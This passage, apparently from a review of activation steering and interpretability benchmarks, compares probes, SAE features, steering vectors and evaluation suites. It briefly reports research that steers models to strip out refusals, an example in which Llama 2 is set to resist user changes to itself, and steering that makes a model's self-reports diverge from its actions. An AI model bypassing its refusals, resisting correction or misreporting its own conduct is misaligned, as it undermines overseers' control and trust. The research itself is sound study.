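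Reading and steering can still work together if each has its own vector. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions. They used a probe to choose which questions to steer and DiffMean to steer them. This replaced more of the models' uncertain wrong answers with "I don't know" than steering every question did, with the same loss of correct answers. On uncertain errors, "I don't know" responses rose by 29 percentage points with the probe and 25 without it for Llama, 25 and 12 for Qwen, and 17 and 15 for Gemma. Heyman and Vandeputte's PSR also uses separate vectors for the gate and for steering.

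### Features that respond and features that act

An SAE feature has separate vectors for reading and steering but may still be useful for only one of these tasks. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model write about it. Besides the output score, they compute an input score. They take the tokens that activate a feature most strongly and measure what share of them are also among the words the feature's direction should promote.

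The feature that responds to "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. The "hair" feature that steers well has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 6,800 random features from all layers of two Gemma models and found few that scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while high output scores were mostly in the last third.

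Features in the middle layers mostly scored low on both measures, but they may still be able to steer the model. Both scores depend on the words a feature promotes directly, so they can miss a feature that works through later layers, for example by changing the tone of a whole answer.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*) tested whether SAEs with more understandable features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict which new passages would activate it, and they scored steering with AxBench's method on 100 concepts per SAE.

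The interpretability and steering rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. If we ignore ties, this means the more interpretable of two random sparse autoencoders (SAEs) steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token. For those with about 520 or 820, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

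Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. These features steered 52.5% better on average than those chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score, but the correlation between interpretability and steering scores fell to about zero. The drop may be partly statistical, because selecting only strong features can reduce the variation in steering scores and so weaken the correlation. A weak relationship still makes sense, because this interpretability score measures how predictably a feature activates, not how it affects the model's output.

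### When a label describes only part of the effect

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked more closely at what a few features do. They varied the steering strength, combined several features and compared them with random directions, whereas researchers often check a feature's name by steering with it at one typical strength.

One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B is most active when the model says that, as an AI, it has no thoughts or emotions. If the feature caused these disclaimers, amplifying it should produce more of them. On questions such as "Are you sentient?", it produced fewer:

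| Amount added along the feature's direction | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model often adopted the voice of a philosopher instead, with phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". But most of these answers were badly repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A simpler check for looping words and very short answers found no problems.

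A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting 200 units lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label would suggest, and 88.9% of the answers remained free of heavy repetition. But the most consistent effect, which the label missed, was that the model spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6% of answers.

It is unclear how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent change of this kind. Qwen's text usually became incoherent before its style could change, so the screen couldn't rule out such changes in other models.

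Steering with several features at once can also have effects that don't appear when researchers steer with each one alone. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features related to philosophy and self-description left recipes and instructions intact. Suppressing all three together sometimes produced text that kept the structure of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. It never happened in 360 answers with five other sets of three features. Those sets damaged the text in other ways, so the effect depended on which features the researchers suppressed and not only on the size of the intervention.

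### Many vectors can have the same effect

Zou and colleagues treat successful steering as causal evidence that a direction matters to the model, but a vector can steer successfully without being the one the model uses to represent the concept. To a first approximation, adding αv to an activation changes an output score by α(g·v), where g is the score's gradient with respect to that activation. Changing v in any direction perpendicular to g therefore leaves the effect unchanged.

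In the earlier examples, the French direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the gradient was (1, 1, 0). The vector (0.6, 0.8, 1) has the same dot product with the gradient, 1.4, so it steers equally well. But using it as a detector changes the readings for the two French tokens from 2 and −0.2 to 7 and 4.8. With the threshold at 1, it would classify both as French.

Real gradients vary from text to text, so fewer vectors are interchangeable than this example suggests. Even so, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) found that adding a perpendicular component to a steering vector barely changed how well it worked, across several models and traits. They conclude that we can't tell from a model's behaviour which of these vectors, if any, is the model's own representation.

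In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors directly match SAE features by using SAEs to break down vectors for 950 concepts, made with four methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The feature for the right concept was among the 20 strongest in at most 0.4% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because SAEs learn to break down whole activations, while a steering vector is usually a difference between activations. Steering vectors can therefore include negative amounts of a feature, which a standard SAE can't represent. AxBench's feature labels are also sometimes wrong, so Shukla may have looked for the wrong feature.

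### Hewitt's counterexamples

Hewitt tested two common assumptions about directions: that a larger amount of a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Chris Olah of Anthropic has stated both explicitly. Hewitt's results contradict both assumptions. One vector steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, and the sum of two vectors steers towards an unrelated third task.

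Ordinary network components can produce this behaviour. Suppose that adding αv activates one neuron in a later layer with strength ReLU(α − 1) and another with strength ReLU(α − 3). Per unit of strength, the first neuron adds one unit of gloom to the text, while the second adds one unit of French and removes three units of gloom. At α = 2, the text gains one unit of gloom and no French. At α = 4, the neurons have strengths 3 and 1, so the gloom cancels out and the text gains one unit of French.

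These results refute the claim that every direction in activation space has a single meaning that scales and adds. But they are consistent with the weaker claim that some concepts correspond to directions, as Hewitt acknowledges. They are also consistent with the measured success of linear probes, since the experiments tested the effects of adding a vector rather than whether researchers can read a concept.

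One objection to trained steering vectors is that they are unnatural. Training can search thousands of dimensions and find a vector that has strange effects, even though the model may never produce anything like it on its own. Hewitt replies that DiffMean and SAE directions are no more natural, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define it precisely.

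The reply is a fair warning about steering, because developers do use trained vectors. It is less convincing as an argument about how models represent concepts, because Hewitt's experiments don't test whether the vectors that a model writes into its own residual stream scale and add. Nobody trained Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's disclaimer features to behave oddly, so they are closer to a natural example, but the evidence comes from very few features.

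### Can readability predict where steering will work?

Some measures of readability help predict whether a steering vector will work. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering is more effective when the two classes are well separated and when the differences between matched pairs point in similar directions. Neither measure is conclusive. In the earlier multiple-choice example, balancing the answer letters gave the differences (2, 6) and (2, −6). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, a poor score on the second measure, but their average, (2, 0), is exactly the right direction.

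In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on each layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Probe accuracy therefore gave almost no guidance about which layer to steer.

The logit lens predicted steering much better. Billa measured its accuracy at each layer, which is how often the correct next word already has the highest score there. For each of 24 concepts with two possible answers, Billa compared the highest accuracy at any layer with the largest increase in the target word's probability from DiffMean steering. Across five models, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

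Billa steered Gemma-2-2B towards "Paris" on prompts about London. At layer 22, where the lens could read some of the answers, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the network, where the lens could read none of the answers.

Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens can't read and steering can't change. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or more on the larger ones. One of the clear exceptions was whether a number is odd or even, which the lens read with an accuracy of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003.

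Choosing a layer with the lens worked well on four of five broader groups of prompts, giving at least 99.7% of the largest possible effect. On geography, the chosen layer gave only 0.1%. Two of the four successes are less informative because Billa computed their steering vectors from only three or four prompts with the target answer.

The lens probably works because Billa's vectors represent answers. In a late layer, the difference between prompts that lead to "Paris" and prompts that don't contains much of what makes the final matrix score "Paris" highly. Steering there is close to raising the word's score directly. Steering toward an answer is a poor model for steering toward concepts such as sycophancy, which don't correspond to one word. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering works best for such concepts near the middle of the network.

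*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a different pattern for function vectors, which carry an instruction such as turning a word into its plural. Each vector is the average activation after 15 correct examples of a task minus the average after 15 incorrect ones. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering with these vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, but the lens could find the correct answers only in layers 28 to 32. Using the lens to choose which layer to steer would therefore have been a serious mistake.

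By a stricter count, steering without readability occurred in only 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, although Nadaf describes it as universal. In those 10, steering succeeded more than 10% of the time, but at every layer the lens's top ten words included the right answer at most 10% of the time. In most of the other cases where steering worked, the answer was readable through the lens at some layer, but not at the one where steering worked best.

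The two sets of results are consistent if the best layer depends on what the vector encodes. An instruction has to be added early enough for later layers to carry it out, but an answer can be added near the end. Nadaf's vectors support this explanation. Even those that made the model answer correctly more than 90% of the time promoted no coherent set of words when Nadaf applied the final matrix to them directly.

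*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in three models that process text, sound and images. The best layer for reading emotions with a probe ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, adding a joy direction at the probe's best layer, the last of 28, raised a classifier's joy score by only 0.02, the same as adding a random direction did.

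Wang, Dang and colleagues report that steering elsewhere was about 26 times as effective, but that figure comes from comparing one layer with four steered together, which raised the score by 0.55. A fairer comparison is with a single middle layer, which raised the score by 0.15. With only 30 prompts, that increase wasn't clearly different from zero.

Steering several layers may help because later layers can undo a change made at one layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model with a probe's weights at a layer where the probes were close to their most accurate, but the model's behaviour didn't change. Probes on the following layers detected the change to the representation, but it faded within a few layers. Steering over a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output.

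## Why is there no shared standard for comparing these tools?

Researchers have many benchmarks for these tools, but they don't agree on which ones to use. In October 2026, two teams each reviewed existing steering benchmarks before presenting their own. Cai and colleagues compared RealControlBench with seven others, and SteerScope's developers discussed five. Only AxBench, CLaS-Bench and SteerEval appeared on both lists. Cai and colleagues chose the categories for their comparison, and RealControlBench is the only benchmark in it that fully covers all of them.

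Two other benchmarks are specialised. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with each other.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Steering towards concepts and detecting them | Side effects other than lost relevance and fluency |
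| SteerScope | Concept steering, eleven side effects, other languages, amount of training data | Detection |
| SteeringSafety | How steering one safety behaviour changes others | Comparison with prompting |
| FaithSteer-BENCH | Steering at a fixed strength when the prompt changes | Side effects on text quality and safety |
| SteerEval | Increasingly specific targets for language, sentiment and personality | Tool use and tasks with several turns |
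| RealControlBench | Instructions, tool use, mathematics, length of reasoning, unsafe commands | Detection |
| CLaS-Bench | Steering the output into any of 32 languages | Every other kind of concept |
| RepBench | Detecting 94 targets on unfamiliar datasets | Steering, apart from two experiments |
| SAEBench | Eight measures of quality for more than 200 SAEs | Ranking other tools |

These benchmarks can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Prompting scored far above DiffMean in AxBench's first results, but DiffMean scored higher on CLaS-Bench. For CLaS-Bench, Gurgurov and colleagues translated 70 questions into 32 languages and steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer each version in each language. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the relevance of the answers. DiffMean averaged 84.5 out of 100, while the two prompting baselines averaged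 67.7 and 67.3. DiffMean beat both baselines in 26 languages, though it scored only 8.5 for Tibetan and 15.6 for Maltese.

Both results could be right. The language, like lowercase text, applies to the whole answer, which suits a fixed vector. DiffMean also had 10 million tokens of text per language on CLaS-Bench, compared with 144 short texts per concept on AxBench. The prompts were weaker too, because Wu and colleagues had a language model write one for each concept, whereas CLaS-Bench only adds a sentence such as "Respond in German". Asking for English this way scored only 7.1. Llama can write English, so something was probably wrong with that baseline.

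### Data, judges and strengths

Even benchmarks that share a list of concepts, as AxBench and SteerScope do, can use different data. AxBench's positive and negative examples come from different writers, and DiffMean can pick up that difference. For SteerScope, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both, and the two examples in each pair answer the same instruction. The same DiffMean formula therefore produces different vectors on the two benchmarks.

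The choice of judge can change what counts as success. Suppose a steered model gets a request for help with a crime and replies with a poem about Spain. In their experiments on refusal, Li and colleagues looked for set phrases that signal a refusal, so the poem would count as a successful removal of refusal because it contains none of them. SteerScope's developers instead use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether the answer is unsafe, and a harmless poem wouldn't count as a jailbreak. A tool that makes a model incoherent could therefore look very effective on the first test but harmless on the second.

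Researchers also choose the steering strength in different ways. Wu and colleagues choose one for each concept. SteerScope's developers compare tools across a range of strengths, then fix one strength per tool for their tests of other languages and of training data. For example, a tool might work best at strength 1 for "baseball" and strength 3 for "legal language", scoring 1.2 at the right strength and 0.2 at the wrong one. It would average 1.2 with a separate strength for each concept, but only 0.7 with one of those strengths for both. A prompt that averages 0.9 would therefore rank below the tool when strengths are chosen per concept and above it when a single strength is used.

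Even specialists can miss such differences. Jørgensen and Hansen repeat Arad and colleagues' mistaken claim that AxBench used one strength for every feature. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped their SAE features, whereas Wu and colleagues added the feature's direction, so "strength" means something different in each paper.

Copying a setting exactly doesn't always make results comparable. SteerScope uses layer 20 for all single-layer tools, partly to match earlier work on HyperSteer and PSR. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B but only 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B, so a difference in results between the two models could come from their size or from the layer's relative depth.

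### Is LoReFT steering or fine-tuning?

The claim that prompting beats steering depends on which tools count as steering. LoReFT changes a model's activations without changing its weights, but it learns those changes from examples, much as LoRA learns its matrices. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, while SteerScope's developers count it as activation steering.

AxBench's original ranking depends on whether LoReFT counts as steering. Prompting scored highest, followed by LoReFT and LoRA, which AxBench classed as fine-tuning, and then by ReFT-r1, the best of the tools it classed as steering. This put prompting first, fine-tuning second and steering third. If LoReFT counts as steering, steering moves ahead of fine-tuning, and prompting's lead over the best steering tool on Gemma-2-2B falls from 0.14 to 0.003.

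LoReFT can reasonably be grouped with LoRA by someone who wants to avoid a training run, or with DiffMean by someone who wants to leave the weights unchanged. GPT-6 Astra's weight edit is hard to classify for the opposite reason, since it changed the weights but worked like steering. Researchers could avoid this confusion by naming the tools they compared instead of reporting that one category won.

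### Nobody has a list of a model's concepts

Researchers can check a spam detector against emails that people have labelled. Checking an SAE the same way would require a list of every concept the model represents and the direction for each. No such list exists, so researchers rely on indirect measures, most commonly how well an SAE rebuilds activations and how few features it needs to do so.

These proxies can improve while the features get worse, as happens in feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, so text about pigs activates both. Training can make the SAE sparser by turning the mammal feature into one for mammals except pigs. Text about pigs then activates only the pig feature, and the SAE can reconstruct the activation just as well if the pig direction also includes what the mammal direction used to add. But anyone who uses the mammal feature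 to detect mammals will miss the pigs.

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to catch such problems. They tested seven SAE designs on eight measures, including how often absorption occurs and whether editing one fact about a city leaves other facts about it unchanged. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. It did slightly worse than other designs on the usual proxies, so researchers who looked only at those would have rejected it. But it was much better at keeping concepts separate, and its advantage grew with dictionary size.

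But the new measures are proxies too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's tests after helping to develop the benchmark. Two of them failed. One was spurious correlation removal (SCR), which works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to recognise a profession on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men.
2. Find the N SAE features most closely linked to gender and set them to zero.
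3. Measure how much better the classifier now recognises the profession.

If the SAE represents gender with a few separate features, removing them should help. Chanin computed the score repeatedly while training four SAEs. With N = 500, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With N = 10, a standard setting, the score still fell for two of the four SAEs.

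The other failed test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether other classifiers become less accurate. Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094. The scores varied so much that if two SAEs were tested once each, a difference smaller than 0.083 could be due to the seed alone.

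The remaining tests were better but still often failed to detect the small differences that SAE designers usually care about. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best each time. The most reliable of the audited tests used the 113 probing datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, whereas SAEBench's original probing test used five.

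Chanin also compared some scores with SAEs' true quality by training the SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. SCR was negatively correlated with true quality when N was large. This is the closest anyone has come to checking the scores against known answers, but the artificial activations are sums of directions by construction. If real models represent some concepts in other ways, an SAE could do well on this test and still miss those concepts.

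### Most tests use small open models

Gemma-2 became the usual test model largely because its SAEs were available in 2024. Steering a model requires access to its activations, and comparing SAEs with other tools requires a trained SAE. Wu and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B for AxBench because Google had published SAEs for them. Google had also published SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter version, but not the list of concepts that AxBench needed. Later teams used the same two models, often to compare their scores with AxBench's.

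The other steering benchmarks also rely mainly on small models. CLaS-Bench uses two models with 8 billion parameters, and RealControlBench uses three with 8 or 9 billion. Model size can affect tools differently. In AxBench, the score for prompting rose by half from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, while DiffMean's stayed the same. The gap could be even wider on a leading model, which these benchmarks can't test.

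Companies usually let outsiders see what their best models write, but not the models' activations. The experiments on Claude's and Gemini's activations described above all came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other researchers can't repeat them or try a rival tool on the same activations. Replaying an agent's actions through an open model, as in AgentDecept, is no substitute, because it produces the open model's activations rather than the agent's. Tests on open models therefore can't settle which tool works best on the systems most people use.

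### Questionnaires and behaviour can disagree

Even if all teams agreed on the data, judge, strength and model, they could still rank the tools differently if they measured different outcomes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers steered four open models towards taking risks, then measured the models' answers to questionnaires about themselves and their actions in games.

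One questionnaire asks about personality in general and the other about willingness to take risks. In one game, the player turns over cards for points and can lose by going on too long. In the other, the player earns more by pumping up a balloon, but it may burst. The researchers built directions in nine ways, from four kinds of source:

- instructions for the game, such as to turn over as many cards as possible
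- the model's own choices, by comparing situations in which it tended to turn over many cards with those in which it turned over few
- descriptions of a person who takes risks, for example by investing in speculative stocks
- broad personality profiles that never mention risk

They added each direction to the activations, then subtracted it, and measured how far the result moved. To judge whether a movement was large, they divided it by the standard deviation of the movements that random directions caused. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these units from the random average, in the intended direction. The table gives the medians:

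| Source of the direction | Effect on games | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The descriptions and profiles together passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 game tests. The directions from the model's own choices passed in all 16 game tests. A benchmark would therefore rank the personality profiles far above the directions from the model's own choices if it used questionnaires, but reverse the order if it used games. Raising the steering strength didn't remove this difference between questionnaires and games.

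Game instructions seem to be an exception, because they affected both. But much of their effect on the games came from superficial cues. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for features such as task wording and references to large quantities, then removed them from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on the games, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

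The directions that changed the games and those that changed the questionnaires were nearly at right angles, and removing one kind from the other left 92% to 102% of the effect. Adding one of each moved what the model reported and what it did the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the questionnaire direction moved them opposite ways in 77% of cases. Steering can thus make a model describe itself as more cautious while it plays more recklessly.

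The vectors from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched to the other game, so they may represent a strategy for one game rather than a general tendency to take risks. The results therefore don't show that the models have such a tendency and misreport it. All four models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Still, many steering papers measure success with questions about what a model would do, and this study gives a strong reason to test what it does as well.

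### What have the proposed remedies fixed?

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at a common procedure in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They asked for tests on open-ended text, attention to the probabilities the model assigns to text, scores that are comparable across behaviours, and a comparison with the unsteered model.

Two of their examples show why the first two matter. In one, they told Llama 2 never to let users change it, then used CAA to make it accept changes. Asked to authorise a more formal tone, it chose "yes" when given two options, but without options it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. In the other, they steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one next year. It chose to wait, even though the steering had made the short-term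 answer more likely. At the key word, the model gave "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each, so another random draw could have produced the opposite answer. Without steering, no short-term word was among its ten most likely.

Their procedure uses 50 prompts per behaviour, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. It measures how steering changes the probability of each continuation separately, which distinguishes tools that promote a behaviour from tools that suppress its opposite. For example, CAA for short-term thinking made the unwanted continuations less likely, but it also made the wanted ones slightly less likely. A score based only on the difference between the two would not show that both had fallen.

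However, the model never writes anything in this procedure. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Pres and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 might not write such text itself. A tool could pass and still make the model produce gibberish when it writes freely. The procedure also has no rule for choosing the steering strength, and its baseline is an unsteered model rather than a prompted one, so it can't show whether steering works better than prompting.

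The 2025 surveys helped organise the field's vocabulary, but a survey can't make incompatible experiments comparable. For example, Wehner and colleagues' favourable assessment of steering conflicts with AxBench's direct comparison from the same year.

Li and colleagues tried to standardise only the data. They repeated two published steering experiments with the same model, method and tests, but computed the directions from public benchmark datasets instead of the original examples.

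The first experiment concerned refusal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The new direction detected harmful requests as well as the original, with AUROCs that differed by at most 0.0004, but it steered less well. Across five ways of using it, the model behaved as intended on 82% to 91% of prompts, compared with 99% to 100% for the original. The second experiment used CAA to change how likely Llama-2-7B-chat was to choose false answers on TruthfulQA. Steering up and down moved this probability over a range of 13.4 percentage points with the original data and 10.5 with the new data, so the new direction kept 78% of the effect.

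This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace custom examples with public ones. But the data still matter a lot, since changing them alone reduced the effect by 22%. By comparison, the new training objective in RePS raised the average AxBench score by 11%. If two teams test different tools on different data, we can learn little about the tools from a gap of this size. A detection test would not have shown the loss in the refusal experiment, because the two directions detected harmful requests equally well.

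RepBench leaves the other choices open. In these two experiments, Li and colleagues kept the original layers and scoring methods, and in the second they also matched the length of the original vector. Other teams would still have to agree on all of these. The second experiment used a single public dataset, so it doesn't test RepBench's main idea of combining several.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (August 2026) addresses a narrower problem. Suppose a model wrongly answers "true" to some logic questions, and steering corrects it. The vector may have improved the model's reasoning, or it may just make the model answer "false" more often. The paper proposes steering the model on similar questions that it already answers correctly. If accuracy on those questions falls sharply, the vector has only changed the model's preference for an answer.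 The paper also recommends comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after steering, and reporting how closely the vector matches the directions that raise the scores of the answer words. These checks take little effort and would catch the kind of letter preference that Gao and colleagues found in CAA vectors. But counting answers works only when there are a few fixed options, so it doesn't help with steering a model's tone or honesty in open text.

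### The case against choosing one standard now

SAEBench shows the risk of settling on a standard too early. Chanin calls it the de facto standard for SAEs, yet two of its tests can give an SAE a higher score when it gets worse. SAE designs improve through many small changes, and each team builds on whichever version scored best in the last comparison, so a bad test can affect more than one paper. If journals had required good scores on SCR, one of those two tests, researchers would have had a reason to make their SAEs worse.

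A standard also favours the tools that existed when researchers wrote it. AxBench tests concept detection using a number for each text, which suited the tools of January 2025. Natural language autoencoders and MAEMs came later and produce text, so their scores would also depend on the grader that turns their output into a number.

Users also want different things from these tools. Someone who monitors millions of conversations needs very few false alarms. For a user who wants answers in Swahili, the score in that language matters more than the average. On CLaS-Bench, DiffMean has a higher average than prompting, but it scored 49.8 in Swahili, where prompting scored about 80. A single ranking would hide such differences. Karvonen and colleagues likewise argue for measuring SAEs in several ways because no single ideal measure exists.

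Without a standard, each team can also choose the settings that suit its own tool. A standard for reporting would reduce this problem without forcing everyone to use the same test. Pres and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what a steered model's text must show before they claim success. Teams could also report who wrote the data, which judge graded the answers, which layers they tried and how they chose the steering strength. Most usefully, they could publish the steered answers, so that others could grade them again with a different judge or average the ratings differently. With Arad and colleagues' answers, for example, anyone could work out how much of the improvement in SAE scores came from the order of averaging.
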